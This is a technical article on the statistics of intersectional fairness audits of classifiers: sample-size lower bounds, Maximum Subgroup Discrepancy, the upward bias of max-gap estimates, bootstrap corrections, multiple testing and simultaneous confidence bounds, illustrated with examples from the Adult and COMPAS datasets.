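The squared Hellinger distance, H², measures how much a single record helps to tell the two populations apart. Each record contains a group and a decision. For each combination of group and decision, we take the square root of its probability in each population and square the difference between the roots. H² is the sum of these squares. It is 0 if the populations are identical and 2 if they have no kind of record in common.

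Records from the other |G| − 1 groups are equally likely in both populations, so they add nothing to the sum. Only the group that differs adds anything, and it makes up just 1/|G| of the population. For ε = 0.1 and many groups,

H² ≈ [(√0.5 − √0.6)² + (√0.5 − √0.4)²] / |G| ≈ 0.0101/|G|.

In general H² is roughly ε²/|G|, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the simpler upper bound H² ≤ 4ε²/|G|. (One inequality in their proof is reversed, but the bound still holds for any collection of at least five groups.) A single record is therefore weak evidence, both because it probably comes from a group without the disparity and because people in the group with the disparity are still selected 60% of the time instead of 50%, which is a small difference.

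For n independent records, the squared distance becomes 2(1 − (1 − H²/2)^n), which is at most n × H². It therefore stays small until n reaches order |G|/ε².

The last step is an argument from the statistician Lucien Le Cam. Any test amounts to a list of the datasets for which the auditor will declare the classifier unfair. If the two populations produce every such list with nearly the same probability, the auditor will raise the alarm nearly as often for the fair classifier as for the unfair one. The largest possible difference between those probabilities is the total variation distance, and it can't exceed the Hellinger distance. So for every possible test,

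2 × error probability ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − (1 − 2ε²/|G|)^n)).

The proof makes the auditor's job easier than it is in practice. An auditor who knew these two populations would know which group to check and could ignore the others. In a real audit, any group could be the one with the gap, and some groups will look unusual by chance.

The number of groups matters here only because it determines how small each group is. If the groups differ in size, the same argument works with the smallest group's share in place of 1/|G|. Two groups with shares of 99.9% and 0.1% therefore require about as much data as 1,000 equally sized groups.

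### What 50,000 records can and cannot do

Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the largest number of groups for which their bound allows an error probability of 45%, only slightly better than tossing a coin. With 50,000 records and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 2^17.6, or 199,500 groups, which allows at most 17 binary attributes. At this limit, the average group has a quarter of a record, so most groups have none.

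Few auditors would accept a 45% error probability. For 1%, the same formula requires (1 − 0.02/|G|)^50,000 to be no more than about 0.52, which limits the number of groups to 1,528. Monteiro Paes and colleagues don't report this calculation. Ten binary attributes produce 1,024 groups and eleven produce 2,048, so eleven are too many.

Ten attributes may still be too many, because the bound proves only that auditing more than 1,528 groups at this error rate is impossible. With 1,528 groups, the average group has 33 records. Even if the auditor knew which group to check, the best test for telling a rate of 0.5 from 0.6 with 33 records would be wrong about 28% of the time.

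A direct calculation gives a stricter limit. The auditor would need about 530 people in the suspect group to bring that test's error down to 1%, and 50,000 records divided equally are enough for only 94 groups of that size. Seven binary attributes already produce too many groups (128).

With four attributes, there is enough data to tell a max-gap of 0 from one of 0.1. Four attributes produce 16 groups with about 3,125 records each, so by the union bound, every observed rate is within 0.036 of the true one with 99% probability. These calculations don't show whether there is enough data for five or six attributes.

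| Binary attributes | Equal groups | Records per group | Can the auditor detect a max-gap of 0.1 with 1% error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 3,125 | Yes |
| 5 or 6 | 32 or 64 | 1,563 or 781 | Not settled by these calculations |
| 7 or more | 128 or more | 391 or fewer | No |

Larger gaps can be detected with fewer records, but some groups are too small to provide convincing evidence of any gap. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* calculates this "resolution limit" from the group's size and the overall rate of negative decisions. In a simplified version, a classifier that rejects half of all applicants will reject all four members of a group by chance one time in 16. That isn't significant at the usual 5% level, so a group needs at least five members. If the classifier rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 29 members for rejecting all of them to be significant.

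One response to the lower bound is to weaken the criterion. Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose CVaR fairness, which averages the gaps of the worst-treated groups instead of taking the single largest.

### Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy

Another response is to compare shares of the population instead of rates. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, introduced a measure of the difference between two populations, μ and ν. It is the largest value of

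|μ(S) − ν(S)|

over all subgroups S, where μ(S) and ν(S) are the subgroup's shares of the two populations. The subgroups include every combination of attribute values, whether it fixes all the attributes or only some of them. To audit a classifier, the auditor can take μ to be the people it accepts and ν the people it rejects. If Black women are 4% of the accepted and 9% of the rejected, their discrepancy is 0.05.

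The metric can also compare a training dataset with a census, or one region with another, so it is useful for checking data before anyone trains a classifier.

Its sample bound is linear in the number of attributes. If the auditor has at least N records from each population and there are d binary protected attributes, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

true discrepancy ≤ observed discrepancy + 4√((2d + ln(2/δ))/(2N)).

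The proof again uses a union bound, here over at most 3^d subgroups. The formula contains 2d because the logarithm of 3^d is less than 2d. An attribute with more than two values must first be converted into several yes-or-no attributes, so seven racial categories could count as seven attributes.

For ten attributes, the formula requires about 19,500 accepted and 19,500 rejected people to achieve a margin of 0.1 with 95% confidence. Going to twenty attributes raises the number of subgroups from about 59,000 to 3.5 billion, but raises the number of people needed in each population only to about 35,500. The formula's constants are also looser than necessary, and applying Hoeffding's inequality directly reduces the requirement for ten attributes to about 3,100 people in each population.

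If the classifier accepts few people, the size of the accepted group limits the audit. At an acceptance rate of 5%, the auditor would need about 62,000 records to get 3,100 accepted people.

Many other measures of the difference between populations need exponentially more data as attributes are added. Total variation, for example, is half the sum of the differences over all the full intersections, so chance errors in many small groups accumulate. Suppose a perfectly fair classifier accepts 1,024 people and rejects 1,024, and both populations are spread evenly over the 1,024 intersections of ten attributes. The true total variation is 0, but the observed value averages about 0.52. The observed maximum discrepancy averages no more than about 0.11, because it uses only the largest difference.

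Němeček and colleagues tested this on ten comparisons using 2018 US census data, with up to 14 protected attributes and more than five billion possible subgroups. They computed each measure on samples ranging from 1,000 records to the full dataset. Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy approached its full-data value with relatively few records, while total variation and the Wasserstein distances converged slowly. Maximum mean discrepancy did about as well, but it has no comparable guarantee and doesn't identify the subgroup responsible. The search covered only subgroups with at least ten records. *humancompatible.detect* (2025), a Python toolkit, includes Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy and returns the subgroup with the largest discrepancy.

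### Why comparing shares is cheaper

Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy might seem to escape the |G|/ε² lower bound, but it measures something closer to Kearns and colleagues' size-weighted gap. In a 2026 follow-up, Němeček and colleagues proved that the two are proportional. Let s be a group's share of the population, r its selection rate and a the overall selection rate. The group makes up sr/a of the accepted people and s(1 − r)/(1 − a) of the rejected people. Subtracting one from the other gives

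discrepancy = s × |r − a| / (a(1 − a)).

The discrepancy's numerator is the size-weighted gap, and its denominator is the same for every group, so the same group is worst under both metrics. But the discrepancy is 4 times the size-weighted gap when the classifier accepts half of all applicants and 21 times when it accepts 5%. An auditor who switches between the metrics therefore has to convert the limit. At an acceptance rate of 50%, a limit of 0.005 on the size-weighted gap becomes a limit of 0.02 on the discrepancy.

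The metric takes little data to estimate because a small group can't produce a large discrepancy, however badly the classifier treats it. Suppose a group has a 1% share and a selection rate of 0.20, when the overall rate is 0.50. It makes up 0.4% of the accepted people and 1.6% of the rejected people, so its discrepancy is only 0.012. An estimate with a margin of 0.1 can't distinguish this from 0. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used a population with 1,024 groups and a gap of 0.1 in one of them for their proof. The discrepancy there is 0.0004, and detecting it would again take a very large sample.

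Learning a copy of the classifier has a similar weakness. Ajarra and Basu describe audits that query a model until they can reconstruct it and then measure the fairness of the copy. The number of queries needed is typically of order d/ε², where d is now the complexity of the class of models the auditor assumes contains the classifier. This number doesn't depend on the number of groups. But they point out that the procedure ignores group membership while learning, so the copy may be less accurate for some groups than for others. A copy that agrees with the original on 99% of the population could be wrong about every member of a group with a 1% share.

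## Why does the largest observed gap overstate the true one?

The plug-in estimate of the max-gap, which treats the observed rates as the true ones, is too high on average. Chance moves some groups' observed rates away from the average and others towards it, and the largest observed gap tends to belong to a group that chance has moved away from it. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it affects any search for extremes. Simon and Simon (2013), in *On Estimating Many Means, Selection Bias, and the Bootstrap*, warned that naive estimates of the most extreme of many effects can be severely biased.

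### The proof

Lum and colleagues used Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a quantity's absolute value is at least the absolute value of its average. Suppose a group's true rate is 0.02 above the overall rate, and chance moves its observed rate up or down by 0.07 with equal probability. The observed difference is then +0.09 or −0.05, which averages to the correct 0.02. But the gap is the absolute value of the difference, so the observed gap is 0.09 or 0.05, which averages to 0.07. If the true gap were 0.10, the observed gap would be 0.17 or 0.03, which averages to the correct 0.10 because the difference is positive in both cases.

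So no group's observed gap is too low on average. Now let g be the group with the largest true gap. In any sample, the largest observed gap is at least as large as g's, because g is one of the groups. Therefore

average largest observed gap ≥ average observed gap of g ≥ true gap of g,

and the true gap of g is the true max-gap. (Lum and colleagues wrote out the proof for the average gap across groups and noted that similar arguments cover the maximum.) This is a statement about averages over many samples, so the observed maximum can still be too low in a particular audit.

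### A hundred groups with no disparity

The inequality doesn't show how large the overstatement is. Suppose a classifier selects each person with probability 0.5, regardless of group, so the true max-gap is 0. An auditor has 5,000 records and divides them into either five groups of 1,000 or 100 groups of 50.

| | 5 groups of 1,000 | 100 groups of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of each rate | 0.016 | 0.071 |
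| Expected largest gap, in standard errors | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Expected max-gap | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Expected max-min difference | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The average maximum gap of 0.19 comes from the binomial distribution. A group of 50 has only a 1.5% chance of an observed rate at least 0.18 away from 0.5, but with 100 groups, there is a 79% chance that at least one is that far off and a 48% chance that at least one is off by 0.20 or more. Adding up such probabilities for every possible gap gives the average.

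A perfectly fair classifier would therefore seem to have a gap of 19 percentage points between some group's rate and the average. The lowest and highest observed rates would typically be about 0.32 and 0.68, a ratio of less than one half, so the classifier would also fail the four-fifths rule.

The expected max-gap rises from 0.02 to 0.19 mostly because the groups are smaller. Dividing the same records among 20 times as many groups makes each standard error about 4.5 times larger, while having more groups only doubles the number of standard errors by which the worst estimate is off. With 1,000 groups and still 50 people in each, the expected max-gap would rise only to 0.24.

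The overstatement nearly disappears when one group is far from the rest. If one of the 100 groups had a true selection rate of 0.10, its observed gap would average about 0.40, and noise would almost never give another group a larger one. But if its true rate were 0.40, the expected max-gap would be about 0.2, twice the true value. That group would have the largest observed gap only about one time in ten, so the auditor would usually identify the wrong group.

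### Finer groupings look less fair

The max-gap is therefore a poor way to compare groupings with different numbers of groups. Noise alone could produce a max-gap of 0.02 by race and 0.19 by race, age and disability, so an auditor who finds these values can't conclude from them that the classifier is gerrymandered. Lum and colleagues give the example of a text classifier with 15 age groups and 40 language groups. If the records are spread evenly across the groups in each case, the classifier will tend to look less fair by language even if the true disparities are the same.

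Simulations from 2022 divided 5,000 people evenly among 5 to 150 groups and spaced the groups' true accuracy evenly between a lower limit and 0.9, with 1,000 repetitions for each setting. All six summary measures examined, including the max-gap, the max-min difference and the variance, came out too high, and the error grew with the number of groups. The error may not follow the number of groups when group sizes are uneven, because a few groups, one of them tiny, can produce a larger error than many groups of moderate size.

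One remedy is to compare the disparity observed in each grouping with the disparity that noise alone would produce. *Intersectional Fairness* (2023) proves that under perfect fairness, the variance of observed success rates grows exponentially as attributes are added. With evenly split binary attributes, for example, each new attribute halves the size of the groups, which doubles the variance of their observed rates. The paper proposes metrics that use this growth as a benchmark.

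A developer who ignores this bias may respond to an observed gap of 0.19 by retraining the classifier with a fairness constraint. Lum and colleagues warn that this could make the classifier less accurate for every group to fix a disparity that does not exist.

### Why the ordinary bootstrap makes things worse

A bootstrap confidence interval may not reveal that the largest observed gap overstates the true one. The usual 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the values recalculated on the redrawn samples. Fairlearn offers such intervals for its largest difference between groups.

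However, the bootstrap adds sampling noise to observed rates that already contain it. Suppose a group's true rate is 0.50 and its observed rate is 0.62. The bootstrap resamples from data with a rate of 0.62, so some resamples have a rate of 0.70. Across all groups, the resampled rates have about twice the variance of the observed ones. In the example with 100 groups, the true max-gap is 0, the observed one averages 0.19, and the resampled one averages about 0.27. Even the lower end of the interval would typically be around 0.2, so the interval would exclude the true value and the auditor would confidently report unfairness that doesn't exist.

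A representative sample is not enough to make the bootstrap reasonable for a maximum over many small groups, although Fairlearn's guide suggests it is. The guide's list of limitations also omits the upward bias.

More data may not solve the problem, because the maximum has a kink wherever groups tie, as they all do when a classifier is perfectly fair. If two groups share the largest gap, widening one group's gap raises the maximum, but narrowing it leaves the maximum unchanged, because the other group still has the old gap. The standard theory of the bootstrap requires a statistic without such kinks. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) and *Valuing Winners* (2026), both on randomised experiments, explain that the ordinary bootstrap is therefore inconsistent for a maximum. Its 95% intervals narrow as the sample grows, but the share that contain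 the true value need not approach 95%.

*Improved small-sample inference for functions of parameters in the k-sample multinomial problem* (2024) found in simulations that bootstrap confidence intervals for the largest of several proportions contained the true value too rarely in small to moderate samples. Intervals from the paper's alternative method contained it at the stated rate or slightly more often.

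### The double-corrected estimator

Lum and colleagues derived a correction for a different summary, the variance of the rates across groups. The variance is easier to correct because its bias has an exact formula:

average observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error.

In one of their simulations, 100 groups of 50 people all have a true accuracy of 0.8. Each rate has a squared standard error of 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032, so the observed variance averages 0.0032 although the true variance is 0. Subtracting an estimate of the average squared standard error removes the bias. (Cochran introduced this correction in 1954, and it later became popular for combining the results of separate studies.)

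This works for a single estimate but fails inside a bootstrap, because the resampled rates contain two layers of noise and the formula subtracts only one. For a group of n people with true rate p, the variance of the resampled rate is

2p(1 − p)/n − p(1 − p)/n².

With p = 0.8 and n = 50, this is 0.0063, almost double the original 0.0032. The double-corrected estimator therefore works as follows:

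1. Within each group, draw as many people as the group contains, with replacement, and calculate the group's resampled rate.
2. Calculate the variance of these rates across groups.
3. For each group, put its resampled rate in place of p in the formula above.
4. Average the results over the groups and subtract the average from the variance in step 2. If the answer is negative, replace it with 0.
5. Repeat many times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the interval.

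Lum and colleagues tested the intervals on 1,000 simulated datasets for each of four scenarios, all with 5,000 people in 100 groups. The groups had either 50 people each or between 10 and 90, and true accuracy was either 0.8 in every group or spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 across groups. The table gives the percentage of 95% intervals that contained the true variance.

| Scenario | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
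|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy, equal sizes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.7 |
| Equal accuracy, unequal sizes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.3 |
| Unequal accuracy, equal sizes | 15.4 | 67.6 | 94.9 |
| Unequal accuracy, unequal sizes | 10.4 | 60.4 | 93.0 |

When the classifier was equally accurate for every group, not one of the uncorrected or once-corrected intervals contained the true value.

They also applied the estimator to the Adult dataset, which has records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. They trained a classifier on 70% of the records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and it was 87.3% accurate on the rest. They then compared five racial groups, eight age groups and their 40 intersections. The groups were very uneven in size. White people made up 86% of the test set, and the oldest age group made up 0.1%, or roughly 15 people.

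For true positive rates, the uncorrected intervals for race and for age both excluded 0, which suggested a definite disparity. The double-corrected intervals included 0, which means the data were too limited to rule out equal rates, not that the rates were equal. The uncorrected result was never good evidence of a disparity, because an observed variance is above 0 unless every group has exactly the same observed rate. Its bootstrap interval will therefore exclude 0 for almost any dataset with several groups.

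### What the variance says about the maximum

The double-corrected estimator does not correct the max-gap. If one group is at 0.30 and the other 99 are at 0.50, as in the earlier comparison of metrics, the true variance between groups is only 0.0004. With 50 people per group, the corrected variance has a standard error of about 0.0007, so the estimator would usually fail to detect this group's disparity.

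The variance limits how large the max-gap can be. For K equally weighted groups with variance V, no gap can exceed (K − 1)√(V/K), because the gaps above and below the average must cancel out and one very large gap would increase V. In the example, this limit is 99 × √(0.0004/100) = 0.198, which equals the max-gap. But an auditor doesn't know V exactly, and if the interval for V extended to 0.0014, the limit would be 0.37, too high to be reassuring.

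### Correcting the maximum itself

Subtracting a fixed amount from the observed maximum doesn't work, because the right amount depends on how many groups have true gaps close to the largest, which the auditor doesn't know. Subtracting 0.19 would be right on average if all 100 groups had equal rates. But if one group had a true gap of 0.40, subtracting 0.19 would turn a nearly correct estimate into about 0.21.

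*Assessing the Most Vulnerable Subgroup to Type II Diabetes* (2022) estimates the largest effect of statins on diabetes risk across subgroups of patients, using a bias correction that adapts to how close the subgroups' effects are. In each resample, the method raises each smaller effect part of the way towards the largest observed one, then takes the maximum. Groups near the top are then treated almost as if they were tied, while groups far below still have little chance of producing the maximum. The method estimates the bias as the average amount by which the resampled maximum exceeds the observed one, and subtracts this from the observed maximum. An auditor could adapt this method to max-gap metrics by entering each group twice, once with its signed gap and once with the sign reversed, since the larger of the two is the absolute gap.

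The guarantees may not carry over to an audit with many small groups. *High-dimensional Data Bootstrap* (2022) notes that Guo and He, who proposed a modified bootstrap of this kind in 2021, proved it valid when the number of subgroups stays fixed as the sample grows. *Valuing Winners* lists other remedies, such as drawing resamples much smaller than the original sample, but warns that resampling methods are sensitive to the user's settings and can take a lot of computing.

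Another approach is to improve the individual rates before comparing them. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) estimated each group's rate partly from related groups, such as others of the same age. They tested this on hospital records of diabetes patients, using samples of 5,000 divided into 32 groups by race, age and gender. Nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 records. Their method and two classical ones, which also pull noisy rates towards a common value, gave much more accurate estimates than the observed rates, especially for small groups.

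Pulling rates together can also hide a real disparity. The James–Stein estimator, one of the classical methods, moves every rate towards the average by the same fraction if the groups are the same size. For the 100 groups with equal true rates, it would cut the expected max-gap from 0.19 to about 0.01. But if one of those groups had a true selection rate of 0.20, it would also shrink that group's gap from 0.30 to about 0.05. Herlihy and colleagues' method can instead give a group its own adjustment when the evidence is strong enough.

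*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a measure that counts only the part of a group's gap that noise can't explain. If the confidence interval for a gap runs from 0.10 to 0.50, the group contributes 0.10, and if the interval includes 0, it contributes nothing. The final score is the average over all groups, so it doesn't estimate the maximum, and one badly treated group among 100 has little effect on it. (Bounds that hold for every group at once give auditors another way to allow for noise.)

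### When a real gap goes missing

The proof of upward bias assumes that every group has an observed rate. A group with no records has no observed rate, so it drops out of the maximum. Fairlearn's *Intersecting Groups* explains that the toolkit shows an empty intersection as NaN ("not a number"). If the classifier treats the missing group worst, the observed max-gap can be far too low.

A group with a 0.1% share of the population has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000 people. In a sample of 5,000, that chance is below 1%, but if only one in ten of the group's members has Y = 0, there is a 61% chance that the sample includes none of them, and the group's false positive rate can't be calculated without them. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) warns that biased data collection can make minority groups even rarer in a dataset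 than in the population, which would make both problems more likely.

Himmelreich and colleagues point out that the accuracy for a group of one is always either 0 or 1. Likewise, if the overall selection rate is 0.5, adding one record to an empty group always takes it from having no gap to having an observed gap of 0.5.

Both errors can occur in the same audit. Suppose 5,000 people fall at random into 1,024 equally likely groups, and a tenth of them have Y = 0. About 630 groups will have nobody with Y = 0, so their false positive rates can't be calculated. Most of the other groups will have only one such person, so their rates will be 0 or 1. The observed max-gap will be close to its highest possible value, even though the audit contains no information about the false positive rates of more than half of the groups.

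Setting a minimum group size reduces the noise but leaves out more groups. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) required at least 100 test records per group on the Adult data, which left many intersections blank. Lum and colleagues caution that removing small groups may further marginalise people who are already marginalised.

Noise can also distract auditors from a real gap in a large group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites surveys that found that ignoring estimation error leads to both false alarms and missed harms, including small but significant disparities in large groups. Suppose a group of 2,000 people has a gap of 0.05, which is more than four standard errors. If a group of 50 has a gap of 0.19 by chance, the max-gap will be 0.19 and won't reflect the 0.05 gap, which has stronger evidence behind it.

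## How can an auditor tell a real gap from sampling noise?

An auditor can check a single group's gap with a significance test. The p-value is the probability of observing a gap at least this large if the true gap were zero. By convention, the auditor flags the group if the p-value is below 0.05. A group of 50 people with a selection rate near 0.5 would be flagged if its observed gap were at least about 0.14.

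A fair classifier still has a 5% chance of failing this test for any one group, so false alarms accumulate as the auditor tests more groups. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. Among 1,000 groups that the classifier treats fairly, the auditor will flag about 50. Even with ten such groups, the auditor has a 40% chance of flagging at least one.

### How many false alarms are acceptable?

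The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of even one false flag to at most 5% by dividing the 5% significance level by the number of groups. With 1,000 groups, the auditor flags only those with p-values below 0.00005. At that threshold, however, a group of 50 people is flagged only if its observed gap is at least about 0.29.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. To limit it to 5% with m groups, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the kth one a limit of k × 0.05/m. The auditor then finds the last p-value that is within its limit and flags that group and every group before it.

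Suppose five groups have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.70. Their limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the auditor flags the three groups with the smallest p-values. The auditor would flag only the group at 0.001 with a Bonferroni correction, and four groups with no correction.

The difference is large when there are many groups. In the table, 950 of 1,000 groups have no true gap, and the other 50 have a true gap of 3.5 standard errors, or about 0.25 in a group of 50 people.

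| Procedure | Expected real gaps flagged (of 50) | Expected fair groups flagged (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction, 5% level | 47 | 48 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% false discovery rate | 37 | 4 |
| Bonferroni, 5% level | 14 | 0.05 |

Without a correction, half of the flags are false. Bonferroni removes nearly all the false flags but misses most of the mistreated groups.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false flags in the whole list, which can be misleading when groups overlap. Suppose an auditor sets that limit at 10% and tests 1,000 fair groups and 90 slightly different versions of one badly treated group. The auditor will correctly flag all 90 versions, and the procedure will allow about nine false flags among the fair groups. Nine false flags out of 99 meet the target, but the list then contains one distinct real problem and nine false ones.

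### Bounds that hold for every group at once

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) presents a way to calculate confidence bounds that hold for all groups simultaneously. The method uses the bootstrap to estimate a margin that contains the largest estimation error across the groups 95% of the time, which means it contains every group's error at least that often. The method needs only the classifier's predictions and the true outcomes for a sample that the developer did not use in training.

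The simplest version works as follows:

1. Calculate each group's observed disparity, which is its rate minus the reference rate.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the records, with replacement, and recalculate every disparity, including the reference rate.
3. For each group, subtract the observed disparity from the resampled one. Multiply the result by the group's share of the original sample and by its share of the new sample.
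4. Record the largest of these numbers over all groups.
5. Repeat many times (Cherian and Candès used 500 resamples in their experiments) and take the 95th percentile, t*.

The lower bound for a group is its observed disparity minus t*/share². Reversing the signs gives upper bounds.

This method avoids the ordinary bootstrap's upward bias by subtracting the observed disparities before taking the maximum, so it measures only how far the estimates move from one sample to another. Cherian and Candès proved that the chance that all the bounds hold approaches 95% as the sample grows. The proof covers any collection of groups with a finite VC dimension, even if it contains infinitely many groups. Bonferroni's bounds also hold at least 95% of the time, but they are wider than necessary when groups overlap, because overlapping groups tend to have similar sampling errors.

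Simultaneous intervals also give an interval for the max-gap. Take a fair classifier again, with 5,000 people in 100 equal groups and a largest observed gap of 0.19. A Bonferroni correction, used here for simplicity, gives each group's rate a margin of about 0.25, so the true max-gap could be anywhere from 0 to 0.44. If the auditor divides the same people into five groups and observes a largest gap of 0.02, the range is 0 to about 0.06.

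### Why small groups get such wide bounds

Without the multiplication in step 3, a group of two or three people would almost always have the largest error, and that error would set the same huge margin for every group. The bootstrap would also be unreliable, because observed rates in tiny groups may not approach the true rates even as the whole sample grows.

But undoing the multiplication at the end means dividing by the square of the group's share, so a group with a 1% share gets a margin 2,500 times as wide as a group with a 50% share. With ordinary confidence intervals, it would be about seven times as wide.

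Cherian and Candès therefore recommend rescaling the errors before taking the maximum. For groups above a chosen minimum share (1% in their experiments), the margin is then inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, as in an ordinary confidence interval. Below that minimum, the margin again grows with the square of 1/share. If a group with a 1% share has a margin of 0.05, a group with a 0.1% share has a margin of 5, which is useless because a gap can't exceed 1. Rescaling also makes the bounds slightly wider for the largest groups.

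In one simulation, Cherian and Candès examined a linear model's errors over every interval between 0 and 1 with endpoints at multiples of 0.1. They aimed for bounds that would all hold in 90% of trials. The rescaled bounds all held in 88% of trials with 1,600 records but only 81% with 200, so the guarantee is unreliable in small audits. But rescaling greatly increased the method's power. With 1,600 records, the auditor could confirm that the error was below 0.5 for 74% of the intervals where this was true, compared with 38% without rescaling.

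### Certifying and flagging

Cherian and Candès distinguish certifying a group from flagging it. To certify a group, the auditor assumes that its gap is too large until the data show that it is small. Flagging starts from the opposite assumption, that the gap is tolerable until the data show that it is too large.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 in either direction. The auditor can certify a group if the interval for its signed gap runs from −0.02 to 0.03, and flag it if the interval runs from 0.08 to 0.20. If the interval runs from −0.10 to 0.15, the auditor can do neither, and most small groups are likely to be in this position.

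The two tasks also have different error guarantees. For certification, Cherian and Candès limit the chance of issuing even one false certificate. For flagging, they use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate. This choice is reasonable if a flag leads to further investigation, but less so if the developer retrains the model to correct a chance result.

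The proof that Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate here covers groups that don't overlap. It also covers overlapping groups if the outcome is yes or no, as it is for selection and error rates. The proof assumes a known reference rate and a large sample in which no group is vanishingly small. In tests on 2018 census data from California, the observed false discovery rate was at most 4.5%, against a target of 10%. It was below the target because few groups had a true gap exactly at the tolerance, where false flags are most likely.

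They also applied both methods to the risk tool COMPAS, using records of 6,781 defendants. They looked for groups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above average, and flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. The disparity among Black defendants was concentrated among the young, which an audit by race alone would have missed.

They found a different pattern for positive predictive value, the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. They certified with 90% confidence that it was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for White defendants. They also flagged three groups for whom it was more than five points below average: women, women under 25, and White women under 25. Each group contains the next, so the three flags may reflect a single problem.

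An auditor without a list of groups in advance can use half the records to search for groups with large gaps and the other half to test those gaps. Testing on the same records would be misleading, because the search tends to pick groups whose gaps look large by chance.

### Tests that adapt to the size of the group

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) uses different tests for large and small groups. The auditor compares a group's selection rate with the rate for everyone else. If the group and everyone else each include at least 30 people who were selected and 30 who were not, the auditor uses the ordinary test based on the normal distribution. Otherwise, the auditor uses a Bayesian test, which by default starts by treating every selection rate as equally likely, then updates those probabilities with the data. The auditor flags the group if the resulting 95% interval excludes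 a gap of zero.

The Bayesian test prevents absurd results in tiny groups. The test set from the Adult income data included two girls under 18 in the racial category "Other", and the classifier gave both a negative label. These are the intervals for that group and for Black people, where a negative gap means a lower selection rate than everyone else's:

| Method | 2 girls | 1,522 Black people |
|---|---|---|
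| Normal approximation | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.130 to −0.097 |
| Bootstrap | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.130 to −0.098 |
| Bayesian | −0.190 to 0.488 | −0.127 to −0.097 |

Because the classifier selected neither of the two girls, the normal approximation and the bootstrap both give far too narrow an interval. With 1,522 people, the three methods nearly agree.

The Bayesian result for small groups depends heavily on the starting assumption. If all selection rates are assumed equally likely at first, a group with two rejections and no selections has a posterior mean selection rate of 0.25. The rate for everyone else is about 0.20, so the estimate would suggest that the classifier favours a group in which it selected nobody. The interval is wide enough to discourage anyone from relying on this estimate, but the estimate would be misleading if reported alone.

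The paper compared its tests with a fixed limit of 0.10 on the gap, using 20 random splits of the Adult and COMPAS data. The fixed limit flagged small groups whose data couldn't rule out a gap of zero. In the Adult data, it also missed a large group's gap that was below 0.10 but too consistent to be chance. No single limit on the size-weighted gap matched the tests' conclusions either.

The method tests each group at the 5% level without correcting for the number of groups, so an auditor with many groups should add Benjamini–Hochberg or a similar correction. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* describes the method as including such a correction, but the published algorithm has none. The tests also check only whether the gap is exactly zero. In a group of a million people, a gap of 0.002 would usually be statistically significant, though few people would consider it serious. The auditor still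 needs a tolerance to decide which real gaps matter.

### Empirical likelihood

Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, test for disparities by reweighting the records. The auditor starts with equal weights and finds the smallest change that would make every disparity zero. The data are compatible with fairness if a small change is enough, but not if the weights have to become very unequal.

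Suppose a classifier selects 30 of the 50 people in a group, and the reference rate is known to be 0.50. To bring the group's weighted rate down to 0.50, each selected person's weight falls from 1/50 to 1/60 and each rejected person's weight rises to 1/40. The test statistic is

−2 × [30 × ln(50/60) + 20 × ln(50/40)] ≈ 2.0.

If the true gap is zero, this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the result of 2.0 is not significant. With m groups, the auditor finds weights that remove all m disparities at once and compares the statistic with a chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom. This test can detect a disparity but can't identify which groups it affects. To identify them, Tang and colleagues test each group separately and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

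The method makes no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution, but it requires a finite list of groups whose shares don't approach zero. The guarantee for flagging also requires groups that don't overlap, so it doesn't cover a list with both "women" and "women over 60".

In simulations with ten groups and 8,000 records, Tang and colleagues' 95% confidence regions contained the true disparities 95.1% of the time, compared with 92.8% for Cherian and Candès's bootstrap. A simpler version of their method, which measures the change in weights by squared distance, took about two seconds to run the simulation with ten groups and 4,000 records, compared with 28 minutes for the main version and 50 minutes for the bootstrap. However, the comparison used the bootstrap without rescaling and included at most ten groups.

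Tang and colleagues use "certify" in a much weaker sense than Cherian and Candès. They issue a certificate of fairness whenever the test finds no significant disparity. The group in the example above would pass, even though the 95% interval for its selection rate runs from about 0.46 to 0.74, so its gap could be as large as 0.24. An auditor with less data would be even more likely to issue the certificate. Under Cherian and Candès's definition, the group in the example would not be certified at a tolerance of 0.05.

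Tang and colleagues state that the chi-square result still holds when the reference rate is estimated rather than known, but this leaves out the noise in that estimate. If the reference is another group with the same size and variance, the difference between the rates has twice the variance used to compute the interval, so a 95% interval would contain the true difference only about 83% of the time. Their coverage simulations all used a known reference, but their COMPAS analysis used White defendants' observed rate, so its interval of 0.018 to 0.058 for the difference in positive predictive value is probably too narrow. Cherian and Candès avoid this problem by recalculating the reference in every resample.

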